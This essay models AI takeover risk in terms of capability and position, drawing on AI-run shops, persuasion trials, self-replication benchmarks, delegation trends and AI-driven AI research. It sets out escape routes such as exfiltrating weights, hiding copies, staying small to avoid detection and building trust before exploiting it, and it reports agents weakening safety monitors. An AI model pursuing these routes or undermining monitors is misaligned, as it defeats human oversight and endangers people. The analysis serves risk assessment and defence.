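If capability and position are complements, people can stay safe by limiting either one, so they could let a model become as capable as they liked provided that it stayed isolated. If they are substitutes, restricting access protects people only until the model becomes capable enough to do without the access it lacks. A company that relies on restricted access would need to test after each improvement how much the model can do with the same access, because the current model could be safe in either case.

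Over a few minutes, a system often needs both capability and position, because even a very skilled system can't send an email without access to an account. Over months, capability looks more like a substitute for position, since a skilled system might persuade somebody to give it an account or find another way to send the message.

Sotala describes a weakest link that might last longer. An AI that destroyed human civilisation would gain little if it ran on electricity from human-run power plants and couldn't build or operate its own. It would need to be able to rebuild as well as attack. He allows that an AI might attack anyway if it expected people to destroy it soon. Vadim Kosoy, a commenter on his post, added that this protection will weaken as people automate more of their infrastructure. It would disappear with self-sufficient AI, meaning systems that could maintain and expand their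 own physical base without human labour.

Both formulas have a problem when A is zero, because they imply that the system has no strength and can't win, however capable it is. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that anyone who multiplies risk factors has to justify that implication for each route to disaster. A model with no tools can still affect the world through people who act on what it writes, so denying it tools doesn't reduce its position to zero.

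Hirshleifer saw a similar difficulty with the contest function itself. In Tullock's version, a side that commits nothing loses everything, however little its opponent commits. He proposed an alternative in which the chance depends on the difference between the two sides' strengths:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(k(H − S)))

The constant k determines how much a given difference matters. Under this version, a side with no strength still has some chance. Hirshleifer thought it more suitable where there are places to hide, where information is poor and where the winner gets tired or distracted. All three seem likely in a struggle with an AI. A copy of the AI could hide on an obscure server, and people could hold out in places that depend little on computers. Hirshleifer's version also allows one side to give up without a fight, which never happens in equilibrium under Tullock's. In one of his examples, a player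 who values the prize a quarter as much as its rival does commits nothing and settles for a 6.7% share. People might give way to an AI if they thought resisting would do them more harm than good.

### What the formulas leave out

Jia and Skaperdas note that very little research has estimated contest functions from real wars, and nobody has estimated one for a struggle between people and AI. The formulas are useful mainly for showing what follows from an assumption. They also omit several things that could matter more than the choice of exponents.

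Surprise helps an attacker because only the strength its opponents use in time counts. If only a fifth of them respond before it is too late, H falls from 1,000 to 200, and the embedded system's chance rises from 14% to 80%. In the battle data, surprise raised an attacker's chance by about 14 percentage points. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, such as a country's nuclear weapons, from covert ones that work only while secret. An actor can threaten people with a public capability without ever using it, but threatening them with a covert one would give the secret away. The actor therefore has to use the covert capability, and people may get no warning.

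A system's gains can also weaken its opponents. Suppose people's strength of 1,000 comes from 500 units of resources, each with an effectiveness of 2. If the embedded system's 200 units used to be theirs, they have only 300 left and their strength falls to 600. The system's chance then rises from 14% to about 31%. Authority over a power grid or a payment system is like this, because people lose control of whatever the AI controls. Building a new data centre for an AI, however, doesn't take one away from anybody.

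Better AI can strengthen defenders too. If people used AI to double their strength from 1,000 to 2,000, the embedded system's chance would fall from 14% to about 4%. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that AI-assisted research might improve safety testing and defence as well as capability, so nobody can assume which side gains more. It adds that acquiring resources takes time and may provoke a response. A system that suddenly bought many chips might alarm people enough to leave itself worse off.

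Sotala points out that if an AI relies on the human economy, any attack that damages the economy indiscriminately also hurts the AI. This gives the AI a reason to hold back until it can aim its attacks more precisely. The embedded system has a large position in the economy it shares with humans, but its threats to wreck that economy would be less credible than the size of its position suggests.

The chance of a takeover also depends on how many AI systems there are and whether they cooperate. Suppose three embedded systems each have a strength of 400, and each tries to take control for itself. Tullock's formula extends to several contestants by adding each one's strength, raised to the power m, to the denominator. Each system then has about an 11% chance of winning, and people have about a 68% chance of keeping control. If the three systems work together, their combined strength is 1,200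 and their chance of winning is about 59%.

Rivalry between AI systems can, however, make them act sooner. Sotala notes that a system that expects a rival to move first may try to take over even when its chances are poor. Suppose a system has a 35% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in a year, but there is a 50% chance that a rival will have won by then. Waiting gives it only a 30% chance of success (0.5 × 60%), so it does better to act now. Failed attempts of this kind could each kill a great many people, even if no AI ever gained a decisive advantage.

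The formulas describe a single moment, but capability and position both change. In *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (2016), Sotala points out that an AI that had gradually acquired a lot of power could later find a way to become much more capable. In the example, the embedded system would then have both advantages. Pimpale expects slower progress to make a decisive advantage less likely, because several projects would advance together and none would have a large lead. This helps only if the other projects' systems don't share the same aims.

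An isolated system could also use its capability to gain position before it tries to take control. With one unit of resources, its chance of winning is about 1%. Suppose it has a 30% chance of quietly obtaining 50 units, which would give it a strength of 5,000 and a 96% chance of winning. Its overall chance would then be about 29%, even though its current capability and position are the same.

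## How an AI system could turn capability into position

The isolated system's 30% chance of quietly obtaining resources was invented. A realistic figure would depend on how good AI systems are at getting things by their own efforts, which researchers have begun to measure. A system could earn money, persuade people, copy itself onto more computers, or work so well that people give it more to do. The more it could get in these ways, the further its reachable capabilities extend beyond what it can do today.

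| Route | What it starts from | What must go right | Position that results | Where it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earning money | Something to sell and a way to receive payment | Income has to exceed the cost of running the system | Money, and whatever it buys | Sales are too low, or customers talk the system out of its money |
| Persuading people | A channel to someone who has what the system wants | The person has to act without alerting anyone | Access, permissions or trust | People don't engage, or the effect fades |
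| Copying itself | Its own weights and another computer | The copies have to start, keep running and pay their way | Running copies and stored weights | Identity checks, and copies that don't last |
| Being useful | A job, and people who notice good work | The system has to perform well for long enough | Wider permissions and integration | The employer can still take the job away |

Acquiring a position in a test is much easier than keeping it while somebody tries to take it back. A takeover would require both, but nearly all experiments so far have measured only acquisition.

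### Earning money

Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, gives AI agents real businesses to run. In spring 2026 it leased a shop for three years and gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card, internet access and an instruction to make a profit. Luna, which is built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Five months later, $60,000 was left and the shop's revenue was far below the cost of running the AI, according to a reporter's account in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

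Luna's position is also smaller than its job title suggests. The founders had to sign the lease, and their staff still approve significant purchases, according to Moneywise. Andon Labs legally employs the workers. One worker said it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, and he sometimes ignores Luna's requests because he doesn't want to leave the shop floor unattended. When another worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna did nothing decisive until Andon Labs told it to look up the attendance policy, which Luna had written and forgotten. Luna then recommended firing the worker, and people at the company reviewed the decision and carried it out.

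Mona, an agent that runs on Google's Gemini, manages the company's café in Stockholm. It advertised for a barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made job offers by itself, according to Fortune (2026). But Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026) reports that it lost 281,514 of its 300,000 kronor (93.8%) in under three months. That period began in March and the café opened only in mid-April, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), so part of the loss was presumably the cost of opening. Many human owners also lose money in their first year, and one shop and one café are a tiny sample.

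Researchers can repeat the experiment in simulation. In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, dealing with exploitative suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. According to Epoch AI, the score is the final bank balance averaged over five runs. In a competitive version from August 2026, three models ran rival machines on the same street and could email each other under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Andon Labs had estimated that a good strategy in Vending-Bench 2 would make about $63,000 a year, though competition should make that harder. The models also tried to fix prices, but GPT-5.6 Sol soon undercut the minimum price it had suggested. This is limited evidence that different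 AI systems won't necessarily keep agreements with each other.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) comes closest to testing whether an AI business can keep its money when people try to take it. Anthropic and Andon Labs had a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's office. In the first phase, the shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claude into selling tungsten cubes below cost. For the second phase, they switched to newer models, provided better tools, and made Claude research prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then had few losing weeks.

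Claudius was still easy to cheat, however. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a whole department had voted on a name for its AI manager. Claudius then confused naming the manager with electing one, and announced that a staff member called Mihir was now chief executive. The project's overseers had to take back control. When Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test the shop, the reporters manipulated Claudius into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot. Claudius had become competent at ordinary trade, but it couldn't keep its goods or its chain of command when people manipulated it, mostly for fun.

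The AI manager, Seymour Cash, was supposed to stop Claudius from being too generous. It refused more than a hundred requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks it shared Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same underlying model.

Anthropic suspects that many of Claudius's mistakes came from its training to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. This limits what the experiment can show about a misaligned system. One that cared about keeping the money might bargain much harder without being any more capable.

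Even a profitable business gives a system independence only if the profit covers the cost of running the model. Suppose a large model needs eight rented chips at $2.50 an hour each:

8 × $2.50 × 24 = $480 a day

Claude Opus 5's simulated balance comes to about $31 a day, enough to rent those chips for an hour and a half. This comparison understates how long a copy could run on that income, because eight chips can serve many copies at once and a vending machine doesn't need constant attention. A system could also sell more valuable work, such as programming, but it would then compete with every legitimate copy of the same model. If the developer sells that work for little more than it costs to produce, a runaway copy paying ordinary prices for computing power would have almost no margin. Fraud and theft would avoid this problem, but they would also give the victims a reason to look for the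 copy responsible.

### Persuading people

A system with no money can still try to persuade people to give it things. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments involving 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person, and then rated it again. The AI moved their ratings 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues and spent about eight hours researching them.

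The debaters then spent about eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place, but their results didn't improve significantly. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, however, its advantage disappeared. The AI had been making about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the limits cut this to about 12. Participants were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive. A company could apply this result by limiting how much a system may write to the staff who control its access.

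In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the same charity. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, a median of 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

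This fading would protect people better against a system that needs lasting loyalty than against one that needs a single favour. For example, if an administrator shares a password and later regrets it, the password still works until they change it.

Changing someone's mind and getting them to act also seem to be different skills. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed opinions most didn't produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. An AI might likewise do better by looking for people who already want what it seems to offer than by converting its opponents.

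Persuasiveness also depends on more than general capability. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of 19 models and 76,977 participants, found that extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better prompts up to 27%. Both methods mattered more than making the model larger. They also made the models less accurate. A developer could therefore make a system much more persuasive without the general improvement that would prompt new safety tests. Models also can't be relied on to refuse, since the four leading models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) carried out the persuasion task in every conversation.

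All of these trials measured success in a test environment. The participants had agreed to a conversation, usually for pay, and had little to lose. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty outside a paid study may be getting people to engage at all. None of the participants was guarding anything the AI could use, and the donations went to a charity. The trials can't show how often a security administrator would break a rule for an AI, which would be more useful for estimating takeover potential.

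An AI seeking access might need only one person to agree, but one person could also expose it. Suppose each person it approaches agrees with probability q and reports it with probability r, and otherwise does nothing. If a report ends the attempt and the system can keep asking new people, its chance of success is:

P = q ÷ (q + r)

If 2% of staff agree to a request and 10% report it, the chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is at most 2 ÷ 12, or about 17%, however many requests the system makes. A system skilled enough to double the rate of agreement and halve the rate of reporting would raise that limit to about 44%. Training staff would lower it. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) indicates that a brief lesson can help people resist persuasion by AI, at least on political questions.

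### Computing power and copies

In what researchers call autonomous replication, an AI system obtains computing power, copies itself onto it and keeps the copy running without human help. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested the parts of this process separately. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), models' success rate on these tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Current models are stronger than those tested.

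*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, April 2025) has 86 tasks in 20 groups. They cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights out of the developer's control, starting a copy on another computer, and keeping it there. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, and in 9 groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. It could already complete several steps when security was simple. It had the most trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last.

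Allowing ten tries is generous, because a system that succeeds on only one try in fifteen has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. In the real world, the first failure might bring in a security team. Every step also has to succeed. If there are four steps and each works 60% of the time, independently of the others, all four work only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). A system good at one step is probably good at the rest, so the true figure would be somewhat higher.

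*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested 30 models from eight families, each connected to software that let it operate a computer. Some copied themselves without human help. The conditions were favourable because the researchers supplied the computer access, and the models did not have to do the harder work of paying for more machines and keeping them. Two years earlier, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) tested four simple agents on 12 related tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest.

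Progress since then has been fast, but none of these evaluations measured whether copies could survive while capable defenders searched for them. The results could also be too low. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model might hide what it can do during a test.

How much a copy adds to a system's position depends on whether the weights are already public. An open model doesn't need to steal its weights, but one more copy adds little when thousands of people can already run the same model. A closed model would gain much more by copying its weights to outside servers, because its developer could then no longer stop every copy by switching off its own servers. A closed model could also start more instances by buying access to its developer's service, which would be easier, but the developer would still control the servers they run on.

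### Being useful enough to be given more

A system can also gain position by doing its job well, without anyone breaking a rule and without hiding what it does. For example, experienced Claude Code users let it run without approval more often than new users do.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested how much an AI adviser's record affects whether people follow its advice. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser instructed to argue either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the accurate adviser 67% of the time and the inaccurate one 21%. Without that feedback, the inaccurate adviser persuaded them 48% of the time and the accurate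 one 38%, and the researchers concluded that the advisers' records had made no difference.

Trust also began high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. An AI system may therefore earn trust without a long period of good work, as long as it avoids mistakes that people can detect. This is easier when nobody can check its answers until much later.

In one experiment, an adviser gave some students four pieces of correct advice and then a false one, and still persuaded them to accept the false one more often than chance. The experiment involved only 24 people answering quiz questions, so it doesn't show how a company would treat an AI with access to its accounts. But a misaligned system could follow the same pattern by working honestly until it had the access it needed. It would have earned its position through good performance, so an auditor would find nothing wrong with how it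 got there.

The AI-run businesses suggest that a system doesn't always need to perform well to gain position. Anthropic opened Claudius's shops in New York and London because employees there asked for them, although Claudius couldn't yet reliably make a profit on even its most popular products. Andon Labs later gave agents a shop and a café. In September 2026 it announced Pion, a service that lets other people hand a business to agents with email, banking and a phone. People can also extend a system's position out of curiosity, without any effort on its part. These businesses still belong to people who can close them, and none of the experiments tested whether an agent could stop its owner from doing so.

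### Barriers outside the model

**Identity checks** stop a system that has the money and skill to open an account but lacks the identity to do so. Banks generally have to verify who their customers are, and some cloud providers do too. A more capable system could more easily get past checks that rely on documents or a conversation, either by imitating a person better or by persuading one to open the account. Capability helps much less when someone has to appear in person.

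**Lack of legal personhood** means an AI can't own a shop or employ anyone in its own name. Claudius offered an employee $10 an hour to act as its security officer, and another employee had to tell it that it had no authority to hire. More intelligence doesn't change the law, but it could help a system find a way around it. The law professor Shawn Bayern argued in *The Implications of Modern Business-Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2015) that someone in the United States could form a company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw, leaving no human members. Other scholars dispute this.

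An AI system can get around the law more simply if it has a cooperative human owner. The financial company Meow already lets an agent open and run a business's bank account. The agent then has nearly everything an owner has, but no protection from the real owner, because an AI can't sue if the owner takes the money.

Running costs may become a bigger obstacle before they become a smaller one. The strongest models are often expensive to run, and a copy that has to hide can't freely choose where to buy computing power. Better hardware and more efficient models lower the cost of a given level of ability, while higher capability raises what a system can earn. Once its income exceeds its costs, a system could spend the surplus on more copies that also make a surplus, so the change to self-funding could be quite sudden.

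**Slow physical processes** are the obstacle that greater capability weakens least. A more capable manager than Luna could order stock earlier and choose products that people want, but it would still depend on someone to carry boxes in from the van. Such dependence matters a great deal if a system needs its own chip factories, but little if it needs only accounts and copies of itself.

**Detection by people** is a barrier that weakens as a system gets better at hiding but strengthens as it makes more copies of itself. Suppose each hidden copy has a 1% chance of being discovered in any month. With 100 copies, the chance that someone finds at least one that month is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If the system becomes ten times better at hiding, the chance falls to about 10%, but if it then expands to 1,000 copies, the chance returns to 63%. Defenders with better AI could raise the risk for every copy.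 A patient system would therefore have a reason to stay small, or to grow mainly through work that people want it to do.

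## How people and institutions give position to AI systems

AI systems hold most of their position today because people gave it to them, and this kind of position can keep growing without any AI system seeking it. It can also make later systems more capable, because customers provide money and data, and AI developers use their own models for research.

### Delegation under competition

In his 2016 post on how AI systems could gain a decisive advantage, Sotala gives three ordinary reasons for replacing workers with machines: cost, efficiency and quality. A machine can replace a worker even if it is slightly worse, as long as it is cheaper. Older software often needed a redesign for each new task, which limited automation, but a system that can learn many kinds of task removes much of that expense. Sotala expects the incentive to hand over control to grow as more of the economy depends on flexible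 work that only general systems can automate. Systems that started out simple could end up running large parts of society, and they might stop following human instructions.

Competition also wears away the checks that people keep on a system. Suppose an insurer uses a model to settle small claims, and a member of staff reviews every decision. A review takes ten minutes and costs £5. The model gets one claim in a hundred wrong, the average mistake costs £200, and the reviewer catches half of the mistakes. Each review then saves:

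1% × £200 × 50% = £1

The insurer loses £4 every time somebody checks a claim. If a better model makes a tenth as many mistakes, a review saves only 10p. The financial case for review therefore gets weaker as the model gets more capable, and the first insurer to stop reviewing can charge less than its rivals. The insurer doesn't count the chance that the model might one day misuse its authority, because that chance looks tiny to any single insurer and most of the harm would fall on other people.

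In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect that, throughout the economy, companies that insist on strict human oversight will fall behind those that give it up. A human expert also takes years to train, whereas the owner of an AI system can copy it for the price of the computing power. Employers pay social security contributions and minimum wages for people but not for software, so these rules can favour AI over human workers.

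People have already begun to delegate more and to supervise several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) examines the use of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating coding and other work. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and grew fastest outside software development. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI. The figures don't show how carefully users checked the agents' work, but someone who supervises three agents has less attention for each.

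Automating a task doesn't always mean giving up control of it, which leaves a gap in Sotala's argument. Automatic lifts replaced lift operators without gaining control over the buildings. Rules can also limit competition. Autopilots can do most of the flying on a long journey, but airlines don't undercut one another by leaving out the second pilot, because regulators require two. If a regulator required every insurer to have people review its claims, no insurer would lose business to a domestic rival by doing so. This works less well between countries, and the regulator would have to notice the problem before the reviewers were gone.

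Skills can lapse even before a machine takes over the work. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. If a company expects to automate its underwriting in five years, it has little reason to train underwriters now, and students have little reason to choose the career. The shortage of underwriters then makes automation more necessary. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, encountered a mild form of reliance when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. According to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), some developers declined to take part or held work back from the study because they expected AI to speed that work up. They were unwilling to work without AI, though not necessarily unable. But people who never practise a skill eventually lose it, and a company that has given up its old software and suppliers can't return to them quickly.

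### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues also ask how so much delegation would affect a whole society. They argue that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems can't run without human labour. In their example, consumers can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because consumers earn money through useful work of their own. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US GDP for over a century.

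If AI systems did most of the work, income would stop flowing mainly to workers. Strikes would achieve little, since employers could carry on without the strikers. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of the money on lobbying for more of it, so people who lost economic power would be more likely to lose political power too. Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this could happen even if no AI system sought power and each one did what its owner asked, so they think aligning individual systems isn't enough.

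Human disempowerment could take a milder or a more extreme form. In relative disempowerment, people might live well on investments or a basic income while making a shrinking share of economic decisions. This could look like an economic boom, since output would be growing fast. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities because AI systems had outcompeted them for land, energy and raw materials.

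The main objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that the scenario includes only feedback that makes matters worse, and that society in it slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects conflict, reversals and large differences between countries. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door that people decide whether to go through.

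This is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that people might not, because economic pressure spreads into politics and culture. They describe how resistance could weaken but don't show that it would weaken enough to fail, and Jedlička doesn't show that it would succeed. Roland's door analogy fits a single society making a decision better than it fits competing companies, because once one company goes through, the others lose money by staying outside.

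Expectations also affect how much position people give AI systems. Jedlička gives the example of a bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, fear of losing control to AI could lead people to restrict it well before it became dangerous. But expectations could also speed up delegation, because people who disinvest in anticipation of AI taking over help to bring about what they expect.

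The philosopher Bales makes a more general criticism in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. He defines power roughly as whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, as money does. Power in this sense is close to position. He regards the case that AI systems will gain enough of it to radically disempower people as speculative, and thinks that showing this to be likely would take more work. That seems right, because Kulveit and colleagues have shown how people could lose influence step by step but haven't estimated the chance that all the steps happen.

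### Do the owners keep the power?

Even if most people lost influence, AI systems wouldn't necessarily gain it. If a bank replaces its entire staff with a model, the bank's shareholders still own the model. Power has moved from workers to shareholders, which may be bad but isn't a takeover by AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for owners to oversee them closely.

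In *Control Inversion* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes a similar argument about superintelligence. A tool gives power to its user, but he argues that AI will increasingly "absorb power" as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. He says people meaningfully control a system if they can understand it, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He thinks a superintelligence would win any contest with people over these things. Even if it were perfectly aligned, it would think too quickly and deeply for people to supervise it effectively. He also expects companies racing one another to neglect the available methods of control. He concludes that the winner of the race would not possess the superintelligence for long, if at all.

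Aguirre illustrates the problem with a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the speed of her company. While she spends one working day considering a proposal, her staff do fifty days' work. By the time she has an answer, they may have moved on to other questions, and she would probably learn to approve whatever they recommend.

Speed alone doesn't take away the slow executive's control. Many shareholders vote only once a year and know little about what their company does, yet together they can replace the board. The executive could insist that no money leave the company without her signature, but a rival without this rule would move much faster. The analogy therefore depends heavily on competition, which laws and agreements can change. It also depends on who enforces the rule. Shareholders rely on banks, courts and employees to carry out their decisions, and a superintelligence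 might already be doing much of the work of all three.

Aguirre accepts that a controlled superintelligence might be possible in theory if developers expanded its abilities gradually and used formally verified systems, whose properties they can prove mathematically. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of how companies now work. His argument is about systems far more intelligent than people, so it gives little reason to expect the insurer's claims model to absorb any power.

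A company can take such arguments seriously and still be caught in the race. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, discussed Aguirre's paper in his newsletter. In *Import AI 435*, Clark (2025) wrote that reading AI safety papers feels like watching a film in which people disbelieve a warning until it is too late or almost too late. In September 2026 Amodei urged the whole industry to slow down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own progress had roughly doubled in speed over the year to October. Most of that year came before his appeal, so the speedup doesn't show that Anthropic ignored him. Asking everyone to slow down together makes sense if a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

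### How position makes later systems more capable

Money is the most obvious way for position to produce capability. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for computing power, which helps to produce better models and more revenue. By his figures, the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8 times in the part of 2026 he covered. Some of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since its revenue was growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI's was growing three to four times.

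Customers also supply data. When a programmer rejects an agent's work and writes something better, the agent's developer may be able to train its next model on the correction, though many business contracts forbid this.

The company owns the money and data, and the extra capability usually appears in a new model. The old model's position therefore helps a takeover only if some later model has aims that lead it to attempt one. Because the company controls the money, it can also break the loop, for example by spending its revenue on something else.

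### AI systems that do AI research

An AI company can give its models position by having them help build their successors. This work comes with access to code, computing power and experiments, and it can also give a model influence over the next model's training.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how the company's researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in October 2026 agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole increase.

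Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI says humans are "still central to AI development".

The same study contains a rough measure of dependence. The median researcher said they would hypothetically give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. By October the median researcher was using $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher $23,000. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the value of this use had recently been doubling about once a month. Spending can rise because people choose more expensive models, so it isn't a direct measure of research done.

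A job in research can also give a system access to the tools that people use to supervise it. EconoTimes notes that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Whatever the reason, their work gave them the access they needed to do this.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most detailed outside evidence about the effect on AI progress. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate was 1.9 times on the company's version of a general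 capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

These numbers are uncertain for several reasons. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times, perhaps because Anthropic had understated its earlier progress or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Progress may also be slower on messy tasks that are hard to grade. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

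A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the researchers' own work, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple formula in which research labour, L, and computing power for experiments, K, matter equally:

speed of software progress = √(L × K)

Better models come from both software and the computing power used to train them, so Cotra estimates that software progress must have become two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If K stays the same, L has to rise by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. She then allows for the best ideas running out and arrives at about ten times, with a lot of uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally put the boost at about twelve times.

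Other evidence is consistent with a large boost, though not necessarily one of that size. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that, under standard economic assumptions, this increase would still more than double each researcher's effective output. His calculation assumes that new code is as good and as concise as old code, and some of his colleagues disagree with it.

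Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of that acceleration AI caused. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use computing power to run experiments. If AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had good reason to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to L^0.55 × K^0.45, where L is labour and K is computing power. Doubling labour alone makes progress about 1.46 times as fast, while doubling both makes it twice as fast. After allowing for the extra computing power, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

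This matters for policy because Tadepalli concludes that limits on computing power for research would be more effective than they first appear. It matters less for the question of whether position produces capability, because a job in the laboratory and a larger supply of chips are both forms of position, although the company controls the chips and could reassign the job.

### A toy model of the loop

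A pair of equations can represent how capability and position feed each other:

dC/dt = b × P

dP/dt = k × C − r × P

C is capability, P is position and t is time in years. Position raises capability at the rate b, and capability attracts position at the rate k. People withdraw position at the rate r, for example by cancelling contracts or restoring human review. All the values below are invented, because nobody has measured them.

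In the long run both quantities grow at the same rate, g. The first equation then gives g × C = b × P, and the second gives g × P = k × C − r × P. Combining them gives:

g² + r × g = b × k, so g = (√(r² + 4 × b × k) − r) ÷ 2

Suppose b is 0.2 and k is 0.3. If r, the rate at which position is withdrawn, is 0.1, capability and position grow at a rate of 0.2 a year and double about every three and a half years. Raising r fivefold, to 0.5, only halves the growth rate to 0.1 a year, so they double about every seven years. Growth never reaches zero, however high r is, because the system keeps its capability and continues to attract new position.

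In this model, giving out less position works better than taking more of it back. With r at 0.1, cutting k to a third of its value slows growth as much as raising r fivefold. A single large withdrawal does less than either. If people took away all of the system's position once, while r was 0.1, and then went back to their old habits, they would delay its growth by only about two and a half years.

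The model so far assumes that progress never gets harder. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic, although the company redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra still expects ideas to become harder to find, so AI's boost to researchers would have to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. A crude way to include this is to add a drag, d, that increases with capability:

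dC/dt = b × P − d × C

The drag makes withdrawal much more effective, as these long-run growth rates show.

| Withdrawal rate, r | Growth a year with no drag | Growth a year with d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
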